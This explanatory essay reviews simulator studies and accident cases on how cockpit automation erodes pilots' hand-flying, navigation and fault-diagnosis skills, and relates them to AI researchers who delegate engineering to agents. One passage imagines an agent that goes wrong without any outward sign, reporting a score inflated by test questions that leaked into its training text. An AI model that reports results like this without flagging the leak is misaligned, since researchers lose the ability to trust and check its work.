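# The decline of manual flying skill under cockpit automation, and what it tells AI researchers who delegate engineering to agents

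## How cockpit automation works and why it might erode skill

Cockpit automation steers an airliner, sets its engine thrust, follows its route and warns of faults. It has made flying safer and saved fuel, but pilots of modern jets now spend most of a flight programming and watching machines. Since at least 1980, trainers and researchers have worried that pilots who work this way become worse at flying by hand and slower to notice when something has gone wrong. The same worry can arise wherever people hand skilled work to a machine and stay responsible for the result. This now includes AI research, where software agents do much of the engineering.

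### What the machines do on an ordinary flight

Four systems do most of the work that pilots once did by hand and in their heads.

| System | What it does | What remains for the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Moves the controls to hold or follow a chosen path | Choosing the path, and noticing if the autopilot disconnects or follows a different one |
| Flight director | Displays which control inputs to make | Making those inputs, if the autopilot is off |
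| Autothrottle (autothrust on Airbus aircraft) | Sets engine thrust | Checking that the aircraft is holding the right speed |
| Flight management computer | Stores the route, tracks position and steers the autopilot from waypoint to waypoint | Entering the route correctly, and checking that the aircraft follows it |

Unlike the other systems, the flight director doesn't move the controls. It puts steering bars or a similar symbol on the pilot's main display, and the pilot moves the controls to match. The pilot is flying by hand, but a computer has already worked out whether to pitch up or turn left. Manual flying therefore ranges from following the flight director with the autothrottle on to raw-data flying, in which the pilot works from the basic instruments alone, with the autopilot and flight director off.

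Before a Boeing 737 flies from Atlanta to Washington, a trip of about an hour and a half in the air, the pilots load the route into the flight management computer at the gate. They enter it as a list of waypoints (named points on the map) with altitudes and speeds, and the computer calculates distances, times and fuel. A typing error at this stage can disrupt the flight. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a NASA review of the human problems that automation raises, describes a crew who entered a northern latitude into their navigation system while in the southern hemisphere. Neither the system nor the crew detected the mistake until after takeoff, and the aircraft had to go back.

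One of the two pilots, the pilot flying, makes the takeoff by hand, usually with the flight director on and the autothrottle setting thrust. US rules prohibit using the autopilot below 500 feet unless the airline has approval to engage it sooner, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General audit of how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees pilot training. Soon after takeoff, the pilot flying engages the autopilot, which follows the flight management computer's guidance through the climb. Pilots have little choice about using the autopilot in cruise, because controllers may separate aircraft above 29,000 feet by only 1,000 feet vertically, and airlines require pilots to use the autopilot to hold altitude that closely.

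Near Washington, the flight management computer calculates where to start the descent, and the crew checks this with their own rough calculation. If a controller wants a different heading or altitude, a pilot dials it into a panel and the autopilot follows it. On the approach, the autopilot can track the radio beams that mark the descent path to the runway until the pilot flying disconnects it and lands by hand.

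The other pilot is the pilot monitoring. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a set of recommendations to airlines, gives this pilot the job of watching the aircraft and its systems, calling out any departure from the intended path, and intervening if necessary. The FAA defines the pilot flying as in control of the aircraft whether the autopilot is on or off, but when it is on, both pilots are in practice watching. An alerting system also displays a message when it detects a fault in an engine or an instrument.

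Estimates of how much of such a flight pilots fly by hand are rough. *Despite Consumer Worries, the Future of Aviation Will Be More Automated* (Rice and Winter, 2019) puts it at three to six minutes on larger aircraft, which would be between 3 and 7 percent of the Atlanta flight. The FAA estimates that automation is in use for 90 percent of flight time, according to an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. But the audit also found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots fly manually, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Airline policies also differ. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009), a doctoral thesis at Cranfield University, describes two prominent European low-cost carriers, one favouring manual flight wherever possible and the other favouring automation.

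Minutes are a poor measure of lost practice. Ebbatson points out that a properly trimmed aircraft needs few inputs in level cruise, so an hour of hand-flown cruise would probably teach a pilot little. Climbs, descents and approaches require far more manual control and thought, and the autopilot now flies most of those as well.

### Why losing the routine work might matter

Engineers of the time largely took it for granted that, because machines are better at moment-to-moment control and people are more flexible, the machine should fly and the person should stand by to take over. Wiener and Curry doubted that a person on standby would stay good at flying. Their evidence was thin and came from airline trainers, who had told them of noticeable skill loss among pilots who used the automation heavily. One training manager wrote that good first officers, after as little as eight or nine months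 on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011, showed "inactivity or complacency" when they went back to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains. The airline doubled their en-route training time. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident attributed to lost flying skill, and they left open how quickly the skill fades and how much practice would preserve it.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation might erode skill. Her five-page paper deals mainly with the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits, and reports no experiment of its own.

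Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they can specify in advance and leave the rest to the operator, including the abnormal conditions they could not work out how to automate. On an airliner, these include contradictory instrument readings. In 2009, the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the airspeed probes, and the crew had to fly by hand. Handling such a case takes skill, which operators used to maintain by doing the ordinary work. Automation takes that work away, so operators meet the hardest cases with less practice than before. Since they usually take over when something has already gone wrong, Bainbridge argues, they ought to be more skilled than average.

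In a table of automation levels, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General lists flying with all automation off as the mode for avoiding another aircraft or recovering from a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Pilots get little everyday practice in this mode, which they would need in an emergency.

According to Bainbridge, some of the skill that operators lose is physical. An experienced plant operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few control movements, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the process swing around the target. Without practice, operators lose their judgement of how much to move a control and when, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may handle the controls like a novice. Faults also become harder to diagnose, because the operator cannot easily tell whether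 a swing comes from the plant or from his or her own clumsy correction.

The rest of the skill is mental. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need to keep track of the current situation. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected doesn't have that time, and can't shut down the aircraft in flight to think. Manual and mental skills can fade at different rates, and in simulator tests they have done so.

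The first people to supervise an automated system had learned the work by doing it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on that experience, which later operators would lack. Better automation also leaves every operator with less practice. The paper's last irony is therefore that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training.

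This argument depends on ordinary work being practice for the rare emergency. That seems likely for a hand-flown approach in a gusty wind, but it is less obvious for a high-altitude stall, since a pilot could fly by hand for thirty years without encountering one. If the routine and the emergency have little in common, automation erodes less useful skill than Bainbridge feared, and rehearsing the emergency in a simulator matters more. But as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach general ways of solving problems.

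### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Bainbridge also argued that automation creates a problem of attention, which would remain even if pilots' skills never faded. Citing vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy down readings without taking them in. And if a computer has the job because it can weigh more information more quickly than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

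Reliable equipment can leave operators less prepared for when it fails. Wiener and Curry reasoned that operators of a very unreliable machine expect breakdowns and become good at handling them, while operators of a very reliable one seldom have to intervene. They worried most about machines in between, which work well enough that people trust them but fail often enough to catch people off guard. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) later reviewed the research and concluded that the high reliability of cockpit automation made the monitoring task worse. The review found little research on whether crews were losing their manual flying skills.

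Autopilots could also disconnect so gently that nobody noticed. Wiener and Curry cite a Pan American Boeing 707 that was cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic when this happened. The aircraft went into a steep descending spiral before the crew acted, and it lost 30,000 feet before they recovered.

It is uncertain how far the laboratory work on vigilance applies to pilots. Those experiments mostly asked people to detect something simple, such as a light, whereas a pilot's monitoring involves reasoning. Wiener and Curry give the example of fuel. An aircraft that is 100 miles from its destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons an hour, needs 50 gallons to get there. If it has only 40 left, the pilot has to combine these readings to see that it will not arrive. In 1980 it was an open question whether people get worse at this kind of monitoring over time, as they do at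 detecting lights.

Some early evidence favored automation. Bainbridge cites work by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

### Decay, failure to acquire and failure to monitor

Skill decay is the loss of an ability through disuse. Trainers told Wiener and Curry that they had seen it in copilots of wide-body jets with sophisticated autopilots, who flew less well when they moved to smaller aircraft with simpler equipment to become captains. The trainers asked these copilots to switch off the automation for a time before the move, and felt that this solved the problem. If they were right, practice could restore the skill.

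A refresher course does little for a pilot who never learned to fly well by hand, so the teaching has to come at the start. Ebbatson notes that the crews who first moved to highly automated airliners had years of manual flying behind them. Many younger pilots start on regional jets and turboprops that are also highly automated, and may have flown nothing else since basic training. Wiener and Curry thought that automating some tasks during early training might help a beginner learn the others.

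A crew that flies well can still crash if it fails to monitor the aircraft. On a clear night in December 1972, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was coming in to land at Miami when a landing-gear light failed to come on. The crew levelled off at 2,000 feet on autopilot and became absorbed in the bulb, which they had taken out and could not get back in. According to Wiener and Curry, the crew did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly spiralling down, although an altitude alert sounded, and they flew into the ground. More hand-flying practice would not have helped them, but a rule that one pilot always watches the flight path, or a warning that was harder to miss, might have.

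Real cases are often harder to interpret. Ebbatson opens with an Airbus A321 whose pilots chose to fly the approach to East Midlands airport, in England, by hand. They forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend, and the aircraft ended up slightly high. They switched the flight director off and continued on raw data. The pilot flying could not hold a steady path, let the speed fall too far, and struck the tail on the runway. Investigators judged the pilot's manual flying inadequate. But a pilot who had lost the skill might fly much the same approach as one who had never had it, and we could tell them apart only by their histories. Closer monitoring would also have caught the missed setting that started the trouble.

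### Researchers who hand engineering to agents

By late 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input, write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of the research. Researchers delegate much of their research engineering, which is the work of building, running and debugging machine-learning experiments. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether cleaner training text makes a model better at arithmetic. A few years ago, the researcher would have written the code to filter the text, started the training run, monitored the error rate, and perhaps spent an afternoon finding out why it had stopped falling. Now the researcher can describe the experiment in a paragraph, and an agent writes the code, launches the run, fixes what breaks and reports a result.

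The researcher still chooses the question, decides whether to believe the answer, and steps in when the agent gets stuck or goes wrong without any outward sign. For instance, a score might rise only because some of the test questions were in the training text. The aviation evidence has to show whether people who give up the routine part of skilled work become measurably worse at doing it, or at noticing the machine's mistakes, and if so, how fast this happens and how much practice is needed to prevent it. AI researchers also need to know how much of the answer applies only to flying.

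## Simulator tests of hand-flying

The most direct way to find out whether airline pilots have lost flying skill is to put them in a simulator, switch off the automation and measure how well they fly. Around 2010, three projects did this with working pilots, one each in the United States, Britain and Germany. All three included a raw-data approach to a runway, which requires accurate flying and gives researchers a fixed line to measure errors against.

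### How an approach is scored

An instrument landing system guides aircraft to the runway with two radio beams. The localizer marks the line of the runway, and the glideslope marks the descent path, usually about three degrees. The pilot's display shows how far the aircraft is from each beam, on a scale marked in dots. European licensing rules allow a pilot to stray by no more than one dot in any direction.

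A dot is a fixed angle, so it represents less distance as the aircraft gets closer to the runway. On the Airbus aircraft in the German tests, one dot on the glideslope is about 0.4 degrees. That is roughly 130 feet of height when the aircraft is 1,000 feet up, and 35 feet when it is 270 feet up.

Researchers often reduce the errors to one number, the root mean square error. They square the error at each moment, average the squares and take the square root, so large errors count for more than small ones. A pilot who stays 0.3 dots above the glideslope gets the same score, 0.3, as one who weaves above and below it by a typical 0.3 dots.

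### Below the licence standard

In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen, an Airbus A320 captain, reported how 30 US airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres: a takeoff, an engine failure during takeoff, a holding pattern, an approach and a missed approach (abandoning the landing and climbing away). The pilots had no autothrottle, flight director or moving map, and nobody briefed them on the manoeuvres beforehand.

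A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5. A 4 meant flying to the standard of the US airline transport pilot licence, which airline captains must hold. A 3 meant small deviations, promptly corrected, which is closer to the standard for a basic instrument rating. A 2 meant a major deviation, such as a pointer at the end of its scale, lasting more than ten seconds.

The average grade was significantly below 4 on all five manoeuvres. Pilots did best on takeoffs, at 3.2, and worst on holding patterns, at less than 2.4. This fits the idea that disuse erodes skill, because pilots hardly ever fly a holding pattern on raw data. But a holding pattern also requires more mental work than a takeoff, so it may simply be harder.

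The pilots expected to do better than they did. All 30 agreed that they could fly a takeoff with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data, and 53 percent agreed strongly. Most also thought their instrument skills had declined, so they seem to have noticed the decline but underestimated it.

One reason might be that they felt they were practising. Eighty percent strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but Gillen points out that the answers don't show whether they were using raw data. Behrend and Lafargue (2019) compared pilots flying with the flight director on and off, and found that using it significantly changed where they looked and how they behaved. They concluded that hand-flying with it on cannot replace hand-flying with it off.

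Gillen had no earlier grades for these pilots, so he could not measure a decline directly. They had presumably all met the licence standard once, but on a test they had prepared for, so part of the gap may be because they had not rehearsed this time. He also could not compare them with pilots new to automation, since all of them had flown highly automated aircraft for more than two years, and 73 percent for at least ten.

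### Recent practice and lifetime practice

Ebbatson wanted to know whether a pilot's flying depends more on practice in the past few weeks or over a whole career. He tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline and published the results with three colleagues in *Ergonomics* in 2010. The pilots had between 500 and 17,900 hours of commercial flying. Some had spent much of their careers on older jets with little automation, while others had flown almost only automated ones.

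Each pilot flew an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. The cloud was too low for a landing, so the pilot had to climb away on the remaining engine. An examiner judged 22 percent of the pilots "tolerable", meaning their flying was not necessarily dangerous but should not serve as an example to others. A second examiner independently graded 16 of the flights and agreed with the first on 15.

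These pilots had volunteered, and they were warmed up because they had just passed a two-day licence check in the simulator. Both facts probably made their results better than those of a surprise test of the whole airline.

Ebbatson also analysed how the pilots moved the controls. A large jet responds slowly, so a pilot can make coarse, unnecessary movements without the aircraft straying far. Frequency analysis separates a control's movements into slow swings, lasting 40 seconds or more, and quicker ones, down to about five seconds. It then measures the power of the movements at each frequency, which is higher when the pilot moves the control further. In an earlier experiment, Ebbatson used this method on students learning to fly a large jet. Over the course, the power of their pitch and roll inputs fell by 60 to 80 percent, while their accuracy in following the beams barely changed. Much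 like Bainbridge's experienced plant operators, they had learned to get the same result with less effort.

For the airline pilots, Ebbatson compared these measures with two kinds of practice, adjusting for total flying hours. He measured recent practice by the number of approaches flown by hand in the past month, which averaged three, and lifetime practice by the hours flown on aircraft with little automation. Total flying hours did not predict performance on any measure.

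Recent practice mattered most for speed control, which is important because an aircraft that gets too slow can stall. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier speed on the approach. The correlation between recent practice and variation in speed was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in how much their speed varied. Lifetime practice had no significant correlation with how well pilots held their speed or path in any part of the test.

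The evidence on control movements is weaker than it looks. Across roughly 70 measures of path, speed and control movement, Ebbatson reports 12 significant correlations with recent practice and six with lifetime practice. But he seems, from the figures, to have used a one-sided test for recent practice, which lets weaker correlations count as significant, and a two-sided test for lifetime practice. With a two-sided test for both, the counts would be about five and six, and chance alone would probably produce three or four of each. The strongest correlation, at −0.51, was between more lifetime practice and gentler use of the rudder in the single-engine climb. Years of hand-flying may leave a pilot with some feel for an unusual manoeuvre, even without recent practice.

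### Long-haul pilots as a low-practice group

Ebbatson's pilots flew short routes, and he suggested repeating the work with long-haul pilots, who get much less practice. The two groups fly similar numbers of hours, but according to Gillen, in a typical 20-hour run of flights a narrowbody pilot may make 12 to 15 takeoffs and landings, while a widebody pilot makes two. Comparing the groups comes close to an experiment that researchers could hardly run, in which a random half of an airline's pilots would stop landing aircraft for several years.

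For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested 126 pilots from a European airline. The airline picked the pilots at random, so the sample did not depend on who was confident enough to volunteer. The pilots flew a raw-data approach to Munich in gusty wind and light rain, with cloud down to 270 feet. Short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator and long-haul pilots an A340 simulator.

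| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flying hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reports scores from the same flights, divided by whether pilots kept correcting small errors or tolerated them. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, the part of the approach that demands most precision, short-haul pilots' average glideslope error was 0.17 dots for those who kept correcting and 0.18 for those who did not, compared with 0.31 and 0.41 for long-haul pilots. At 1,000 feet, those averages correspond to being about 25 feet off the path for short-haul pilots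 and 40 to 55 feet off for long-haul pilots. Long-haul pilots' localizer errors were also about twice as large.

Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul predicted accuracy better than any other factor Haslbeck and Hoermann examined. They concluded that recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school. Among the four groups, the main divide was between short-haul and long-haul pilots, which age does not easily explain. The short-haul captains were nearly seven years older on average than the long-haul first officers, so they should have flown worse if age mattered most.

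*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper from the project, compared only the two extremes. Seven of 27 long-haul captains (26 percent) went beyond the one-dot limit at some point, against two of 30 short-haul first officers (7 percent). But the captains were 20 years older on average, and their last two simulator sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers had been practising manual flying. The gap may therefore exaggerate the effect of everyday flying.

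Even with four groups, the difference between the aircraft remains. The A340 is more than four times as heavy as the A320, and the two may not be equally easy to fly by hand, although Airbus designed them to handle alike and the extra weight might even help in gusts. The long-haul pilots moved the sidestick more, and more often pitched and rolled at the same time, which instructors discourage on these aircraft. Haslbeck and colleagues could not tell how much of this came from lack of practice and how much from the aircraft.

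Fatigue is another possible explanation. Long-haul pilots cross time zones, so they may have arrived at the simulator more tired. In the 2014 comparison, the researchers tested both groups at night to imitate an early-morning arrival. This matched the time of day but could not remove the effects of the previous week's flights.

The A320 and the A340 are both highly automated, so the comparison is between pilots who land often and pilots who seldom do. It provides little evidence of what would happen if the same pilots flew the same routes with less automation. Patrick Veillette came closer to testing that in 1995. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, he compared pilots of automated and conventional aircraft and found that those accustomed to automation strayed significantly further from the ideal path.

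Unlike the Munich researchers, Gillen found no significant difference between widebody and narrowbody pilots. He tested only 12 widebody and 18 narrowbody pilots, and a five-point scale could easily miss a difference of a few tenths of a dot. His widebody pilots also had more experience on older aircraft, which he thought might have made up for their lack of recent landings.

### Danger or rustiness

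Most of the errors in these tests would not have endangered a flight. On average, even the long-haul pilots stayed well within one dot between 1,000 and 270 feet. Below 270 feet, those who tolerated small errors averaged 1.3 dots from the glideslope, but they could see the runway by then, and at that height one dot is 35 feet or less. Stephen Casner and colleagues found in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that pilots' instrument scanning and manual control held up fairly well in a Boeing 747 simulator, even with little practice.

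Real failures that force pilots to fly on raw data are also rare. One airline in Gillen's study had two in ten years, and both crews landed safely.

Some pilots did fly badly enough to matter, though. In *Improving Airline Pilots’ Visual Scanning and Manual Flight Performance*, researchers had 20 airline pilots fly a manual approach in a full-flight simulator and classed some of them as "unstabilized". A pilot whose approach is not stable in path and speed should normally fly a missed approach. But that manoeuvre is also demanding, and the pilots in Gillen's study flew it below the licence standard too.

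Rusty pilots may also have less attention to spare. A pilot who has to concentrate on holding the glideslope is slower to work out why the autopilot failed or to notice that the speed is dropping. Ebbatson's test would not have exposed much of this, because the crews knew in advance which systems had failed and had time to brief themselves. He also expected pilots to perform better in a simulator than in a real emergency. "Rusty" fairly describes most of these pilots when hand-flying is their only problem, but the danger is greater when they have to deal with something else at the same time.

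### One test per pilot

Recent practice is a better predictor of how accurately pilots fly an approach than total experience is. Ebbatson's results support this modestly, and the Munich results support it more strongly. Long-haul captains with about 15,000 hours and three or four landings a month flew less accurately than first officers with less than a quarter of the hours and about 16 landings a month.

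This doesn't prove that more practice would have made the weaker pilots better. Ebbatson's pilots had some choice about when to switch off the autopilot, and those who enjoyed hand-flying or were good at it may have done more. In the Munich comparison, schedules left pilots less choice. The ages of the four groups suggest that many short-haul captains had once been long-haul first officers. If so, their good results hint that the skill returns with practice, but the researchers did not test them before and after the move to short-haul.

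Testing each pilot once also cannot show whether a pilot has lost a skill or never learned it. Friedrich (2021) notes in *The influence of training level* that pilots who start out on highly automated aircraft may never have learned it. Testing the same pilots repeatedly would separate the two. Ebbatson proposed doing this as pilots moved from manual to automated aircraft, but warned that it would be expensive and that some pilots would drop out over the years. Few researchers have tried anything like it. In the FAA-funded study *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) tested some of their 24 pilots twice, but they studied the effects of time away from flying rather than years spent with automation, and they tested mental skills rather than hand-flying.

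## Simulator tests of navigation, fault diagnosis and attention

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of skill that pilots need to fly an airliner without automation. Hand-eye skill means scanning the instruments and moving the controls accurately, while cognitive flying skill means keeping track of position, planning the next step, and recognising and diagnosing faults, including incorrect instrument readings. The raw-data approaches in Munich and elsewhere mostly tested hand-eye skill.

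Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found in 1971 that skill at controlling an aircraft fades more slowly than memory of procedures, which are sequences of separate actions. They trained two groups in an aircraft simulator, giving one group twice as much training as the other, and tested both after four months without practice. The trainees had lost some accuracy in controlling the aircraft, but never enough to matter in operation. They had forgotten much more of the procedures. One likely reason is that a pilot who drifts off altitude can see the error on the altimeter and correct it, while the panel may not show that a step was skipped.

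According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Mengelkoch and colleagues told regulators that pilots need to learn hand-eye skills well and then practise them occasionally, but must practise cognitive skills more often, however well they first learned them. Licensing rules now follow a similar pattern. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly in good weather without passengers, but the limit is six months for flying on instruments.

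Airline pilots who rely on automation haven't stopped flying. They spend hundreds of hours a year watching a computer navigate, and their airlines expect them to check its work. Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and three colleagues reasoned that this might preserve cognitive skill in pilots who followed along closely, but not in those who programmed the computer and then stopped paying attention.

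### Flying a 747 by hand

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, all volunteers from US airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, with 73 percent of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer. A copilot working with the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but never pointed out a problem or suggested a solution.

In the first part of the test, the pilots flew a programmed route at three levels of automation: with everything on, by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and by hand on raw data. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or let a course needle reach the end of its scale. The totals below are sums of their published counts.

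| Phase of flight | Everything on | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 5 of 144 (3%) | 16 of 144 (11%) | 13 of 144 (9%) |
| Approach | Not tested | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 (5%) |
| Missed approach | Not tested | 3 of 64 (5%) | 15 of 64 (23%) |

Only two of the 16 pilots said they flew on raw data at least sometimes to keep their skills sharp. The researchers concluded that the pilots' hand-eye skill was largely intact but a little rusty.

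For the missed approach, the results table and the text disagree about which condition led to more speed errors. In the table, pilots made speed errors on 2 of 32 occasions with the flight director (6 percent) and on 12 of 32 on raw data (38 percent). According to the text, pilots made significantly more speed errors with the flight director. The reported odds ratio of 9.0 doesn't show which is correct, because the counts produce the same ratio whichever condition was worse.

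The table is more likely to be right, because on raw data the pilots also set the thrust by hand, and Ebbatson had found that recent practice mattered most for speed control. In that case, hand-eye skill held up on the approach but not in the missed approach, where pilots on raw data missed more than a third of their assigned speeds. If the text is right instead, the pilots had trouble while the autothrottle was on, which would suggest that they did not fully understand how it behaves without the autopilot. Casner and colleagues suspected a similar problem on the arrival. Either way, "largely intact" overstates how well the pilots' skills held up in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

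Casner's limits were also wide. A needle at the end of its scale is well past the one-dot licensing limit, so this test could not have detected the differences of a few tenths of a dot between long-haul and short-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles*. The two studies are compatible if long-haul pilots fly less accurately than they could, but seldom badly enough to exceed Casner's limits.

### Navigating without the computer

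For the navigation test, the researchers took away the flight management computer and had the pilots use VORs, which are radio beacons on the ground. A pilot tunes a receiver to the beacon, dials in a course and follows a needle. At each waypoint, the pilot has to look up the next leg on a chart and set the equipment again, which the computer normally does. All 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly on VORs when they learned to fly, and none practised with them any more.

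Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a navigation error. Seven (44 percent) misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing. Four of the seven had not set the final approach course printed on their chart and passed at least two nautical miles east of the point. The other three announced that they had reached it when they were at least three nautical miles short of or beyond it. Six pilots flew the wrong heading on the missed approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

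Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the beacon correctly and 15 found their way to it, so the old equipment was not the main problem. Their mistakes came from failing to keep up with the flight as it progressed. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it. The altitude errors averaged almost 4,700 feet, about what one would expect from a pilot who forgot to start descending.

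Only one of the 16 pilots succeeded, but this sounds worse than it was because each had ten chances to make an error. Together they made 27 errors in 160 chances, or 17 percent, compared with 34 in 336, or 10 percent, for hand-flying on raw data. The two tests used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it makes the gap between cognitive and hand-eye skill look smaller than the researchers' summary suggests. The seriousness of the navigation errors is better evidence for a gap, because being thousands of feet too high, or below the minimum altitude in cloud, is a bigger problem than flying 15 knots too fast.

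The study had no comparison group of pilots unused to automation, and no earlier scores for the same pilots. Crews who navigated by VOR every day presumably also missed steps sometimes, especially at an unfamiliar airport, as Memphis was to most of these pilots. So the test shows that experienced pilots navigated poorly without the computer, but not how much better they would have done if they had never relied on it.

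### Faults with no alert

The researchers disabled the cockpit's fault alerts without telling the pilots, then simulated three instrument failures. In the first, the pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude. In the second, the pilot's heading indicator showed the wrong direction. Correct readings were available elsewhere in the cockpit both times. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong.

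| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Went wrong as a result | Diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left their altitude | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left their heading | 9 |
| All airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning | 15 |

The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong but often failed to act on it. Twelve of the 16 pilots (75 percent) followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though the flight director was guiding them correctly. All five who did not check the other altimeters left their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who did check. Checking another altimeter was evidently not enough unless the pilot also worked out in time which one to believe.

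Losing accurate airspeed readings was harder, because no instrument showed the true speed. A pilot can keep the aircraft safe by setting a known pitch and thrust and ignoring the airspeed. Instead, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until they set off the stick shaker, which shakes the control column when the aircraft is close to a stall. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust. All but one of the 16 diagnosed the fault, yet half of the 16 set off the stick shaker between four and 13 times. The other half set it off no more than twice.

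These figures overstate the danger on a real flight. The alerting system would normally have warned the pilots of some faults, and a real copilot with a working altimeter would probably have spoken up. The test measured how well one pilot copes without either safeguard, which is rare but can happen.

Refresher training did not seem to help. Seven of the pilots said that their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and they did no better than the other nine on any of the failures. Casner and colleagues suggested that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which does not prepare pilots for others. Bainbridge had a similar worry about faults that nobody has thought to simulate. However, with groups this small, only a very large benefit would have been visible. Three of the 16 pilots also did not report much training in such problems when they learned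 to fly, so skill decay cannot explain all of the weakness.

### What pilots think about while the automation flies

Automation is supposed to free pilots to think about the flight as a whole. To test whether it does, Casner and Jonathan Schooler, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, put 18 other 747 pilots in the simulator and asked them every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots answered 1 for the task at hand, 2 for something else about the flight, such as which approach to expect, and 3 for anything unrelated, such as dinner.

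The pilots were descending towards New York's Kennedy airport and had to cross two waypoints at set altitudes, one of them also at a set speed. They could let the flight management computer manage the whole descent, or decide when to descend and dial each altitude and speed into the autopilot themselves. When the computer managed the descent instead of the pilots, the share of their answers about the task at hand fell from 50 percent to 27 percent, and the share about planning ahead and other higher-level matters rose from 29 percent to 56 percent.

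The higher level of automation freed time for planning ahead, and the pilots used that time to plan. The share of unrelated thoughts was about the same at both levels, at 18 and 21 percent. These results call for caution because the pilots chose which level to use, and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower one. Casner and Schooler also thought that many of the higher-level thoughts about the flight might have been about getting the automation to work as intended.

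Mind-wandering depended more on how the flight was going. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 21 percent of answers when they were on course to meet their altitudes and speed, and in 7 percent when they were about to miss them. They did so in only 1 of 43 answers when they had their hands on the automation's controls, compared with 25 of 101 when they did not. This is sensible behaviour if trouble gives some warning, but riskier if a fault develops quietly, because the pilot is most likely to be thinking about something else while everything seems fine.

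Casner and Schooler cite evidence that people in general spend about 30 percent of their waking hours thinking about something other than what they are doing. They expected pilots' minds to wander more on a real flight than in their study, because the pilots in the study knew they were being tested and the descent was short and busy.

Casner and colleagues asked their 16 pilots the same question and found a clearer effect of automation. The pilots spent 20 percent of the time on unrelated thoughts with the autopilot on, 12 percent when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7 percent on raw data. The results of the two experiments differ because the autopilot flew the aircraft in both options on the descent into Kennedy, whereas the later experiment included hand-flying, which keeps a pilot busy. On average, pilots who hand over the flying think about other things more, but giving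 a bit more of the work to a computer that is already flying may make little difference.

The researchers also examined whether pilots whose minds wandered more had lost more skill. They found no significant link between mind-wandering and errors in hand-flying, but pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors, with a correlation of .56. They interpreted this to mean that pilots who habitually daydream while the computer navigates get no practice at following the route, and so do badly when they have to navigate without it.

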